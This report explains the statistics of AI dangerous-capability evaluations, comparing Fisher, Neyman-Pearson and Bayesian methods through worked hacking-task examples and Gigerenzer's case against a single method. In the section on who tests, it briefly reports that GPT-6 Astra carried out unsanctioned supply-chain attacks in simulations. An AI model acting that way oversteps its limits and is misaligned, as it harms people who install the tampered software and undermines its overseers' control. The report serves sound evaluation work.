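# Should AI safety evaluations use different statistical procedures for different risks? Gigerenzer's case against a universal method of inference

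## What a dangerous-capability evaluation has to decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or producing a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and sometimes during development. Government institutes and specialist companies run them too. The results inform decisions about how closely to guard a model, who may use it, and whether to release it.

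Those decisions rest on statistics, because an evaluator sees a model make a limited number of attempts at a limited number of tasks and has to judge what it could do when millions of people use it. Statisticians have several rival methods for making such judgements. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, first with David Murray and later with Julian Marewski, has argued that none of them suits every problem. If he is right, evaluators may need different methods for different risks, though it is not obvious which differences between risks should matter.

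### Thresholds

A *danger threshold* is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or withholds release. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine developers have written capability thresholds into their safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also ties the company's risk assessments to California's frontier AI statute and the EU's AI Act.

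OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

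OpenAI went through this process in the summer of 2026 with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. The company went ahead with a broad release, but only a small group of testers would get the full hacking ability, as Fried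 (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

Concluding "we cannot rule it out" takes much less evidence than concluding "it meets the threshold". OpenAI acted on the first conclusion, which is reasonable if overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than delaying a harmless one. But Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict evaluation needlessly restricts useful models and may make people less willing to believe the evaluators when a real danger turns up.

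Gekker and colleagues also show how to turn a vague worry into a number. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system onto the market and fears that software developers employed at critical infrastructure could use it to attack their own employer. These developers already know the site and can program, but they lack the skill to move from one machine to the next inside a network while running malicious code, so that is the capability to test. The threshold is that the system writes code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle that figure before the test, because a dispute about the threshold does far more harm once the results are in.

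*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice at Google DeepMind, where researchers map each threshold to a measurable score. A result below that score supports an "inability argument", which holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm and so needs no special safeguards. Many thresholds have no such score. Most developers rely much less on quantitative benchmarks than xAI and Magic do. According to policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic keeps a list of worrying capabilities for which it has not yet set a threshold.

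### Who tests, and for what

The best-known government evaluator is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 and part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two sometimes work together, as they did on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assessed a Chinese model. Private evaluators include Irregular, which tests hacking ability, and Apollo Research, which contributed to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

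Evaluators usually sort their work by *risk domain*, meaning a subject area of harm. For biological weapons, the cheapest test is a set of questions, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may reach the right answer by understanding it, eliminating the alternatives or guessing, and that the score is the same in each case. An *uplift trial*, which compares how well people perform a task with and without access to an AI model, costs more but comes closer to measuring the actual risk. The organisers might recruit novices, randomly give half of them access to a model, and count how many in each half complete a laboratory procedure.

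For cyber offence, AISI builds "ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than earlier ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's result as 12 runs out of 12.

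Automated AI research is a concern because a model that can do it might greatly speed up the development of further models. Evaluators test for it with research or engineering tasks that would take a specialist hours or more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts results on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself across computers. Evaluators often measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need for it. AISI uses this measure for cyber tasks but calls it an inexact predictor, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

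Tests for manipulation are usually persuasion experiments. Researchers ask people their opinion on an issue, have some talk to a model and others read a text by a human author, then ask again.

Loss of control differs from the other risks because much of the testing concerns what a model tends to do without being asked, which depends only partly on what it is able to do. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations. It did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

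### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose an evaluator uses the 10% threshold from the infrastructure example and treats any model that succeeds more often than that as dangerous. One model makes 20 independent attempts and succeeds in 6.

The 20 attempts are the *sample*. They stand for a *population*, which is all the attempts the model would make at tasks of this kind. It is hard to say exactly what belongs to this population, because software flaws come in so many varieties that no test can include them all. Gekker and colleagues also warn that details as small as coding style can noticeably change how often a model succeeds. We can therefore learn a good deal about how the model does on one task from 20 attempts at it, but perhaps little about how it would do on another.

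The *success rate* in the sample is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Another 20 attempts would probably give a different rate, and the *standard error* measures how much the rate typically varies from sample to sample. For a success rate *p* over *n* attempts, the estimated standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 20, this is about 0.10, or ten percentage points. To halve it, the evaluator would need four times as many attempts.

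A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true rate. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 10% to 50%. An exact calculation is safer for samples this small and gives 12% to 54%. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, at least 95% of the exact intervals they computed would contain the true rate. NIST's charts of Kimi K3's success rates include intervals of this kind.

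A *null hypothesis* is the hypothesis a test assumes is true to measure how surprising the data would be. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is exactly 10%, which would give an average of 2 successes in 20 attempts. The *p value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as those observed. In this case, that is the probability of 6 or more successes, which is about 0.011, or roughly one in ninety. People often mistake the p value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

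Suppose the evaluator must give a verdict, and decides beforehand to call the model dangerous if it succeeds at least 5 times. A *false alarm* is concluding that a model is dangerous when it is not. If the true rate is exactly 10%, this rule raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. A *miss* is concluding that a model is not dangerous when it is. If the true rate is 30%, the rule misses about 24% of the time. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. The power of this test is about 76% against a true rate of 30%, but only 37% against a true rate of 20%. A model with a true rate of 20%, twice the threshold, would therefore pass more often than not, and the evaluator could not tell this from the false-alarm rate.

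The last two terms, *prior* and *posterior*, are an evaluator's probability distributions for an unknown quantity before and after she takes the new data into account. In a simplified example, the true rate can only be 10% or 30%. An evaluator who starts out thinking the two equally likely will put the probability of the higher rate at about 96% after seeing 6 successes in 20. Another evaluator sees the same data, but her experience with an earlier, weaker model had led her to give the higher rate only a 10% chance. She will put its probability at about 71%.

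### Can it, how often, and compared with what?

Evaluators often have to use a single score to answer several questions, including whether the model can do the task at all. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports, for example, that the model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined hacking challenges at least once. This count depends heavily on the number of attempts at each challenge. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

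A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete an AISI range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI also found that the model's results on its ranges were still improving at the largest computing budget tested. Because of results like these, evaluators put a lot of work into *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

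How often the model succeeds is a separate matter. On another of Irregular's tests, a set of longer attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference matters a great deal to an attacker who gets a single chance before the defenders respond, but hardly at all to one who can try a thousand times unnoticed. Similarly, Gekker and colleagues say that a model that solves 5% of a set of tasks may or may not be dangerous, depending on the threat.

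Neither figure shows how much the model adds to what people can already do. Gekker and colleagues distinguish between absolute risk, which comes directly from the AI system, and marginal risk, which is the increase over what existing tools and freely available information make possible. Measuring marginal risk requires a comparison group. Twelve successes in twelve runs at Zero Energy are strong evidence of ability, but they don't show how well a team of human hackers would have done without the model. AISI also ran those tests with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, so the result reflects the model's underlying ability, not what a member of the public could get it to do.

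The wording of a threshold determines which of these things an evaluator needs to know. OpenAI's Critical level is about what a model "can" do and specifies no rate. The 10% threshold in the infrastructure example is a frequency. Gekker and colleagues note that other thresholds use what attackers already have as their baseline. For those thresholds, a success rate alone is close to useless, however precise it is.

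### Risk domains and problem types

Gigerenzer's argument is about the structure of an inference: what is sampled, which hypotheses can be stated, what is known beforehand and how serious each error would be. This report calls this structure the *problem type*. It is easy to confuse with the risk domain, because both are ways to classify evaluations. A regulator who hears that "different risks need different statistics" may well picture one method for biology and another for hacking.

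Grouping evaluations by risk domain gives different results from grouping them by statistical problem. An uplift trial in biology and a persuasion experiment belong to different risk domains, but in both the researchers sample people, divide them at random and compare the groups. Within cyber offence, twelve runs at one simulated network, a trial of novice hackers with and without a model, and a search through thousands of simulations for a rare unsanctioned attack have little in common statistically. Shah and colleagues similarly group risks by structural features, such as whether the user or the AI system means harm, rather than by domains like cyber offence, because risks that share a structure tend to need similar safeguards.

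The question of whether AI safety evaluations should use different statistical procedures for different risks has at least three possible answers. The procedure might depend on the risk domain, which would suit the way developers and governments already organise their testing. It might depend on the type of problem, in which case two teams working on the same domain could rightly use different methods. Or evaluators might use one framework for every risk and change only the numbers they put into it.

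## Fisher, Neyman-Pearson and Bayes applied to the same results

Suppose a model makes 50 independent attempts at a hacking task and succeeds in 2. The evaluator believes that a harmless model would succeed 1% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. In 50 attempts, a harmless model would therefore average 0.5 successes and a dangerous one 5, so 2 successes doesn't clearly point to either. The statistician Ronald Fisher would have used one calculation to interpret this result, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson another, and the followers of Thomas Bayes a third. They also disagreed about the purpose of such a calculation.

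### Fisher's significance test

In Fisher's best-known illustration, a lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first (Fisher 1956, *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a chapter reprinted from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*). Fisher proposes to give her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and ask her to sort them. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a lady with no such ability has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right.

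She might instead get three of the four right, as 16 of the 70 possible choices do. Fisher adds the one perfect choice to these, because a result is not impressive if chance would often produce one at least as good. The probability of doing at least this well by chance is therefore 17 in 70, or 24%, which would convince nobody.

The evaluator proceeds in the same way. Her null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is 1%. Fisher insists that a null hypothesis must be exact, because otherwise there is nothing to calculate from. "The lady can tell the difference" would not do, since it leaves open how often she would be right, and "the model is dangerous" fails for the same reason until someone attaches a rate to it. With a rate of 1%, the probability of *k* successes in 50 attempts is

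P(*k*) = C(50, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(50 − *k*),

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. This gives 0.605 for no successes and 0.306 for one. The p value is the probability of everything else, meaning 2 or more successes, and comes to 0.089. If the model is harmless, a result this high will turn up about once in eleven evaluations.

That is mildly surprising, but whether it is surprising enough depends on whether one follows Fisher's earlier or later advice. In the tea chapter, he calls it usual and convenient to ignore results that fall short of the 5% level, as 0.089 does. *Surrogate Science* (Gigerenzer and Marewski, 2014) summarises his later method, in which the researcher states a null hypothesis, which need not be "no difference", and reports the exact level of significance, but does this only when she knows little about the problem. Under this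 method, the evaluator reports 0.089 and does nothing more with the test.

She can't decide from this calculation whether to release the model, because it includes neither the consequences of a wrong decision nor the 10% rate that worries her. The test also could not have shown the model to be harmless, because Fisher held that an experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never establish it. He thought a single significant result proved little too, since a one-in-a-million chance does sometimes happen. He considered a phenomenon demonstrable only once researchers knew how to run an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result.

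The p value also depends on how the evaluator ran the attempts. Fisher gives the example of an experimenter who puts sugar in all the milk-first cups and none in the others. The lady would notice two groups and would only have to guess which was milk-first, so her chance of a perfect score by luck would be 35 in 70 instead of 1 in 70. His remedy is to randomise the order of the cups. The evaluator faces an equivalent danger if the attempts are not independent. If the 50 attempts were 25 pairs that always succeeded or failed together, the 2 successes would count as only 1 success in 25, and the p value would be 0.22.

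### Neyman and Pearson's decision rule

Neyman and Pearson doubted that a test could provide evidence about any single hypothesis. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they proposed looking instead for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. One such rule is "call the model dangerous if it succeeds at least twice". The rule cannot show whether a particular model is dangerous, but one can calculate how often following it will lead people to call a safe model dangerous or a dangerous model safe.

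The Neyman-Pearson method requires the evaluator to specify more than Fisher's does. She has to state a second hypothesis, here the 10% success rate. Before collecting any data, she also has to choose the number of attempts and decide how many false alarms and misses she will tolerate.

For any given number of attempts there are a great many possible rules. She could, for instance, call the model dangerous only if it succeeds an odd number of times. Neyman and Pearson's central result, now known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma, identifies the best ones. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* gives the modern wording: when both hypotheses are fully specified, the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful of all tests with the same significance level. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The evaluator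 should therefore call the model dangerous when

P(data | dangerous) / P(data | harmless) ≥ *c*,

where the cut-off *c* determines the false-alarm rate. No other rule with that false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate.

To prove this, we can compare the best rule with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate, ignoring the results on which they agree. The results that only the best rule flags all have a ratio of at least *c*, while those that only the rival flags all have a ratio below *c*. Both groups are equally probable if the model is harmless. If the model is dangerous, the first group is therefore at least as probable as the second, so the best rule is at least as likely to detect the danger. The evaluator should therefore flag the results that add the most detection per false alarm, up to the permitted false-alarm rate.

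In the example, the ratio for *k* successes works out at about 0.0085 × 11^*k*. Each extra success multiplies it by 11:

- 0 successes: 0.0085
- 1 success: 0.094
- 2 successes: 1.03
- 3 successes: 11.3

The ratio rises with the number of successes, so the best rules all set a minimum number of successes and call the model dangerous if it reaches that number. This holds for any dangerous rate above 1%, so the evaluator can choose this kind of rule without being sure of the 10% figure. She does need that figure to calculate how often the rule will miss a dangerous model.

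A harmless model gets exactly 2 successes 7.6% of the time and a dangerous one 7.8% of the time, so the ratio is close to 1. Fisher's calculation could not show that this result, which looked mildly surprising for a harmless model, is about as unusual for a dangerous one.

The lemma does not determine where to put the cut-off. Neyman and Pearson compare this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and the ethical views of the time. They write that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

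One simple way to strike the balance is to multiply each error rate by a number for how bad that error is, then add the results. This assumes that harmless and dangerous models are equally common, which is not part of Neyman and Pearson's theory. The last two columns of the table show the totals for two evaluators, one who thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and one who thinks the reverse.

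| Call the model dangerous at | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | Cost if a false alarm is 5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more successes | 0.395 | 0.005 | 0.42 | 1.98 |
| 2 or more successes | 0.089 | 0.034 | **0.26** | 0.48 |
| 3 or more successes | 0.014 | 0.112 | 0.57 | **0.18** |

The evaluator who fears misses should call a model dangerous if it succeeds at least twice, and the one who fears false alarms should require at least three successes. When the model succeeds exactly twice, they reach opposite conclusions from the same data and hypotheses, and neither has made a mistake. An evaluator who thinks a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm should call a model dangerous after a single success, even though she will then raise a false alarm for 39% of the harmless models she tests.

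People who use the 5% level out of habit are also choosing how to weigh misses against false alarms, even if they don't notice. A bar of 2 successes has a false-alarm rate of 8.9%, so they must raise it to 3, which misses 11% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless ones. By the same calculation as in the table, a bar of 3 is better than a bar of 2 only if a false alarm is at least slightly worse than a miss, and few people would say that about a model that might attack a power company.

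The evaluator can reduce the trade-off by making more attempts. With 61 attempts and a bar of 3 successes, both error rates fall below 5%. With 10 attempts and a bar of 1 success, the false-alarm rate is 9.6%, close to the rate in the middle row of the table, but the rule misses 35% of dangerous models, compared with 3.4% in that row.

The choice of what to measure can matter in the same way. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, an investigator has five measurements with a known average and wants to detect an increase in their spread. Two reasonable-looking tests both have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but if the spread has doubled, one misses the increase 42% of the time and the other 49%.

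The miss rates in the table apply only to a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, the evaluation would miss the model about 28% of the time with a bar of 2 successes and about 54% of the time with a bar of 3.

### Inference or decision?

Fisher did not accept that Neyman and Pearson had improved on his tests. The disagreement was already noticeable on 18 December 1934, when he presented *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (Fisher, 1935) to the Royal Statistical Society. *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy* (Lehmann, 1995) describes the meeting as dramatic. Fisher wanted a theory of how to reason from a sample to the population it came from, but Neyman came to think that no such reasoning exists.

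The dispute was still going twenty years later, when Fisher published a 1955 attack whose summary appears in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2019). He complained that others had reinterpreted significance tests as "acceptance procedures", like those a factory inspector uses to accept or reject a batch of goods after checking a sample. He blamed the confusion on the phrases "repeated sampling from the same population", "errors of the 'second kind'" (misses) and "inductive behavior". He wrote that such phrases had often misled mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences.

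Fisher argued that nobody can calculate the probability of a miss from the null hypothesis alone. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, agreed, and said this was why a test needs an alternative hypothesis. A scientist who designs an experiment normally has some idea of what else might be true. If he doesn't, he hasn't thought through what he hopes to discover, and Neyman thought Fisher's tea experiment had this fault.

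Fisher had a loose version of the idea of power. He noted that a lady who is usually but not always right would probably fail his eight-cup test, since the probability of mixing up at most one pair by guessing is 17 in 70. With twelve cups, that probability falls to 37 in 924, so she could mix up one pair and still reach significance. He called the larger experiment more "sensitive". Neyman and Pearson's power quantifies that sensitivity, once someone has specified how good the lady is.

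Neyman also gave an example of the harm done by leaving the number out. In early agricultural trials, Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates tested whether two fertilisers affected each other's results. If the test found no significant effect, they proceeded as if there were none, sometimes with three or fewer plots per treatment. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with three plots this could produce seriously misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested. An evaluator would make the same mistake if she reported that 2 successes in 50 were "not significantly above 1%" and concluded that the model was harmless.

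Fisher and Neyman disagreed more fundamentally about "inductive behavior". In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957), Neyman criticized some of Fisher's own analyses. In one, Fisher studied the inheritance of coat colour in mice, found a p value below 0.01, and concluded that the departures from the expected proportions were "not fortuitous". Neyman pointed out that this does not follow, because a p value below 0.01 occurs about 1% of the time even when the hypothesis is correct. Fisher had instead taken a calculated risk by deciding to behave from then on as if the hypothesis were false, a decision Neyman called an "act of will".

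If the last step is a decision, its consequences should matter. Neyman remarks that he boards an aeroplane firmly convinced that it will not crash, but buys insurance anyway. He therefore objected to fixed significance levels. He might use 0.001 where a false alarm would be serious, but would relax the level to 0.02 or 0.05 where a stricter one would leave the test with little chance of detecting something important. If an experiment was too small to detect an important effect, he thought the investigator should say so and take no definite position.

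Neyman accused Fisher of being too automatic, although Fisher's followers have generally made the same charge against Neyman. Both men objected to mechanical testing when they described other people's methods. Neither of them proposed what Gigerenzer calls the null ritual, the habit of always testing "no difference" at the 5% level.

Fisher's objection to "repeated sampling from the same population" is harder to dismiss. *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?* (Rubin, 2020) traces it through Fisher's writings from 1945 to 1960. An error rate describes a long run of repetitions, so someone has to specify what is being repeated. A factory inspector can point to the successive batches she tests, but a developer tests a particular model once, and the next model will be different. An evaluator could reply that her long run consists of all the models she will ever judge by the same rule.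 That reply is reasonable for an institute that tests dozens of models, but less convincing for a one-off assessment.

Neyman's view of whether a test should lead to a decision fits a danger threshold better than Fisher's, because a developer with a possibly dangerous model has to do something with it, and even waiting is a choice with drawbacks. Fisher's account fits the earlier stage, when a researcher notices something odd in a new model and wants to know whether to look closer. Pearson seems to have been the most relaxed of the three. In his 1955 reply to Fisher, which Error Statistics also reproduces in part, he saw no reason to suppose there was one best way to connect mathematical theory with ordinary rational thought.

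### Bayes

So far no method has given the evaluator what she probably wanted, which is the probability that the model is dangerous. For that, she needs a prior, and Bayes's rule tells her how far to move from it:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Gigerenzer and Marewski note that this rule does not appear in Bayes's paper, which a friend published in 1763, after Bayes's death. Laplace stated it in 1774.

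If the true success rate must be either 1% or 10%, applying the rule takes only the likelihood ratio from the previous calculation, 1.03. Two successes in 50 attempts therefore barely change an evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous. It rises from 50% to 51%, from 10% to 10.3%, or from 90% to 90.3%, depending on where the evaluator started.

But there is no particular reason why the true rate should be exactly 1% or exactly 10%. The evaluator can instead spread her prior over every rate from 0 to 1. The simplest choice is a *uniform* prior, which gives equal weight to equal ranges. Write θ for the true success rate. The probability of 2 successes and 48 failures is proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸. Multiplying by a uniform prior leaves this unchanged, so the evaluator has only to rescale it until the total probability is 1:

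posterior density = 62,475 × θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸.

This curve is a Beta(3, 49) distribution. Under a uniform prior, the two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. The curve peaks at 4%, the success rate in the sample, and its mean is 5.8%. There is a 95% probability that θ lies between about 1.2% and 13.5%. The probability that θ is at least 10% is 0.104.

This figure of about 10% differs from the earlier 51% because the first calculation allowed only two possible rates, while the second allows the full range. Most of the probability now falls between the two original rates, with about an 88% chance that the true rate lies between 1% and 10% and only a 1.5% chance that it is below 1%. Judging by the second calculation, the evaluator's "harmless" and "dangerous" rates both describe this model poorly.

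A uniform prior is also less neutral than it sounds. Before the test, it gives a 90% chance that the model succeeds at least 10% of the time, and a 1% chance that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who expects most models to fail at a difficult hacking task doesn't believe that. She might do better to base her prior on earlier models' results, although that has its own problems.

The evaluator still has to turn the posterior into a decision, but this is easy. Suppose that a rate of 10% or more counts as dangerous and anything lower as harmless. With a 10.4% probability of danger, the evaluator should treat the model as dangerous if a miss would be more than about 8.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Again, two people who agree about the evidence can rightly reach opposite verdicts, because they may weigh the two errors differently.

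Fisher wrote in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) that inverse probability, as Bayesian inference was then called, was "founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected". He made an exception for cases where the population is itself drawn from a larger one whose make-up is accurately known. That exception would cover a doctor who knows how common a disease is, but not an evaluator testing the first model of its kind.

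Harold Jeffreys, a leading Bayesian of Fisher's day, objected that in Fisher's procedure the data can count against the null hypothesis but can never support it. Bayesian Spectacles' *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* quotes his remark that the null hypothesis is "set up like a coconut to stand until it is hit". In the two-rate version of the example, if a model failed all 50 attempts, the result would favour the harmless rate over the dangerous one by 117 to 1. Fisher's p value for the same result is 1, which means only that the test found no evidence against the null hypothesis.

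Neyman rejected both Fisher's and Jeffreys's approaches because he thought they were looking for a formula to regulate everyone's beliefs, and he considered beliefs too personal for that. His objection applies less to a Bayesian who admits that her prior is her own and shows how a different prior would change the answer.

### Two ways to misread 0.089

The number 0.089 has now appeared twice, as the p value for 2 successes and as the false-alarm rate of the rule with a bar of 2. The arithmetic is the same, but the p value depends on the result, while the false-alarm rate depends on the rule the evaluator fixed in advance and stays the same whatever the model does. If her bar is 3 successes and the model succeeds 4 times, the p value is 0.0016, or 0.16%, but her rule still raises false alarms for 1.4% of harmless models.

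The difference matters most when an evaluator changes her threshold after seeing the result. Suppose she planned to require 3 successes, sees 2, and decides that's close enough. If she would have done the same with any harmless model, her real false-alarm rate was 8.9% all along, over six times the rate she would have reported.

The other misreading is to take 0.089 as the probability that the model is harmless and conclude that it is 91% likely to be dangerous. This confuses the probability of the data given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Gigerenzer and Marewski recommend counting cases to keep the two apart. In their medical example, 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease. A test detects 8 of them but also gives a positive result for about 40 of the healthy patients. A patient who tests positive therefore has only a 17% chance of having the disease, although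 the test is wrong about just 4% of healthy people.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 AI models are harmless and 100 are dangerous, with the success rates from the example. About 68 harmless models and 8 dangerous ones will succeed exactly twice in 50 attempts, so roughly 90% of the models with this result are harmless. If 900 are dangerous and 100 harmless instead, about 70 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones will get the same result, so roughly 90% of the models with it are dangerous. The p value is 0.089 in both cases.

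## Gigerenzer's argument against a universal method of inference

An evaluator who sees 2 successes in 50 attempts could report Fisher's p value, follow a Neyman-Pearson rule or calculate a posterior, and mathematics alone does not determine which she should do. Gigerenzer thinks that no method is right for every problem, so she has to look at hers and choose a method that fits. He came to this view while studying how psychologists explain the mind, not while studying AI safety.

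### From theories of mind to advice for researchers

Gigerenzer and Murray (1987), in *Cognition as Intuitive Statistics*, argued that psychologists had turned their own statistical methods into theories of how people think. One example is signal detection theory. Nineteenth-century psychologists assumed that a person hears a faint tone if it exceeds a fixed threshold. From the 1950s, psychologists supposed instead that the mind compares two hypotheses, "noise" and "signal plus noise", and sets a cut-off between them by weighing how bad a false alarm would be against how bad a miss would be. Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, describes signal detection theory as formally identical to Neyman and Pearson's theory.

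Gigerenzer and Murray also complained that psychologists had learned a mixture of Fisher's ideas and those of Neyman and Pearson, without hearing that the two sides disagreed. The psychologist Dominic Massaro agreed in his review of the book that the consequences had been mostly bad. Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, called the underlying assumption "There is only one statistics". He quoted Neyman and Pearson's 1928 statement against it, that in many cases "there is probably no single best method of solution".

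Drawing on this history, Gigerenzer (2004), in *Mindless statistics*, and later Gigerenzer and Marewski advised researchers who analyse experiments in psychology, management and similar fields to stop running the same test on every problem and learn to choose from a *statistical toolbox*. None of these works is about evaluating AI models, so we have to check whether the argument applies to them.

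### Matching the method to the problem

Gigerenzer and his co-authors never set the argument out in premises, but it amounts to this:

1. Every method of inference makes sense only under certain conditions.
2. Problems differ in which of these conditions they meet.
3. No method's conditions hold for every problem.
4. A researcher therefore has to judge which method suits the problem in front of her.

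Gigerenzer and Marewski recommend Neyman and Pearson's theory for repeated random sampling, where a researcher can state rival hypotheses and meaningfully judge how bad each error would be. They recommend Fisher's test when she does not understand what is happening and so cannot state a precise alternative. Bayes's rule is useful when she can estimate priors reliably, as a doctor can from surveys of how common a disease is.

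To illustrate Neyman and Pearson's theory, Gigerenzer describes a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. The plates should average 8 mm across, and an average of 10 mm would endanger patients. The manufacturer thinks it much worse to ship dangerous plates than to stop production needlessly, so she accepts a false-alarm rate of 10% but a miss rate of only 0.1%. (Gigerenzer attaches the wrong Greek letters to these rates, but his meaning is clear because he later says she expects a false alarm on one good day in ten.) If individual plates vary with a standard deviation of 1 mm, she needs to measure only five a day and should stop production when their average exceeds about 8.6 mm.

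Isaac Newton worked on two very different kinds of problem. As master of the Royal Mint in London, he had to make sure that coins contained neither too much gold nor too little. The Mint checked this with the Trial of the Pyx, in which officials put a sample of coins in a box, the Pyx, and tested them against the standard. Gigerenzer and Marewski point out that this trial had the parts of a modern hypothesis test: a null hypothesis (the standard coin), an alternative on either side of it, and a range of results that counted as failure. But Newton never mentioned sampling or statistical inference in the *Opticks* (1704), where he reported experiments to show that white light consists of colours.

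Gigerenzer and Marewski conclude that Newton thought statistical inference necessary in a mint but not in science. His silence is weak evidence for that, since hardly any of the theory existed yet. But the two problems do differ in a relevant way, because coins vary a little and a mint makes too many to test them all, while a prism spreads sunlight into colours every time.

Some AI evaluations, like the prism example, have results that are clear without a p value. OpenAI's Astra models, for instance, plainly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardest simulated network. The toolbox therefore includes descriptive statistics, formal models and methods for exploring data, as well as the three methods of inference. Gigerenzer thinks that in many applications a clear description of the data is all a researcher needs.

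### The null ritual

Gigerenzer's main target is the *null ritual*. It has three steps, which the table compares with what the statisticians themselves recommended.

| | Null ritual | Fisher's later method | Neyman and Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Only "no difference" or "no correlation"; the researcher does not say what her own hypothesis predicts | One exact null hypothesis, which need not be "no difference" | Two stated hypotheses |
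| Standard | 5% by convention; if the result is significant, accept the research hypothesis | No fixed level; report the exact p value, without accepting or rejecting anything | Error rates and sample size, chosen beforehand by weighing costs |
| When to use it | Always | Only when one knows very little about the problem | When one can state rival hypotheses and put sensible costs on the errors |

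The ritual takes its single hypothesis from Fisher's method and its yes-or-no verdict from Neyman and Pearson's, but neither method includes the instruction to do this every time. Researchers who follow the ritual also tend to round the p value up to the next convenient level, such as 0.05 or 0.01, which breaks the rules of both methods.

Gigerenzer blames psychology textbook writers. He once asked a successful textbook author why he had dropped his chapter on Bayesian statistics and the only sentence saying that Fisher differed from Neyman and Pearson. The author replied that his publisher wanted a single recipe. When Gigerenzer asked which theory he himself believed in, the author admitted he was a Bayesian.

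Some of the results are merely silly. Gigerenzer and Marewski describe a survey in which 2,347 people said that altruism differs from heroism and 58 said it does not. The researchers then tested whether the two numbers differed significantly.

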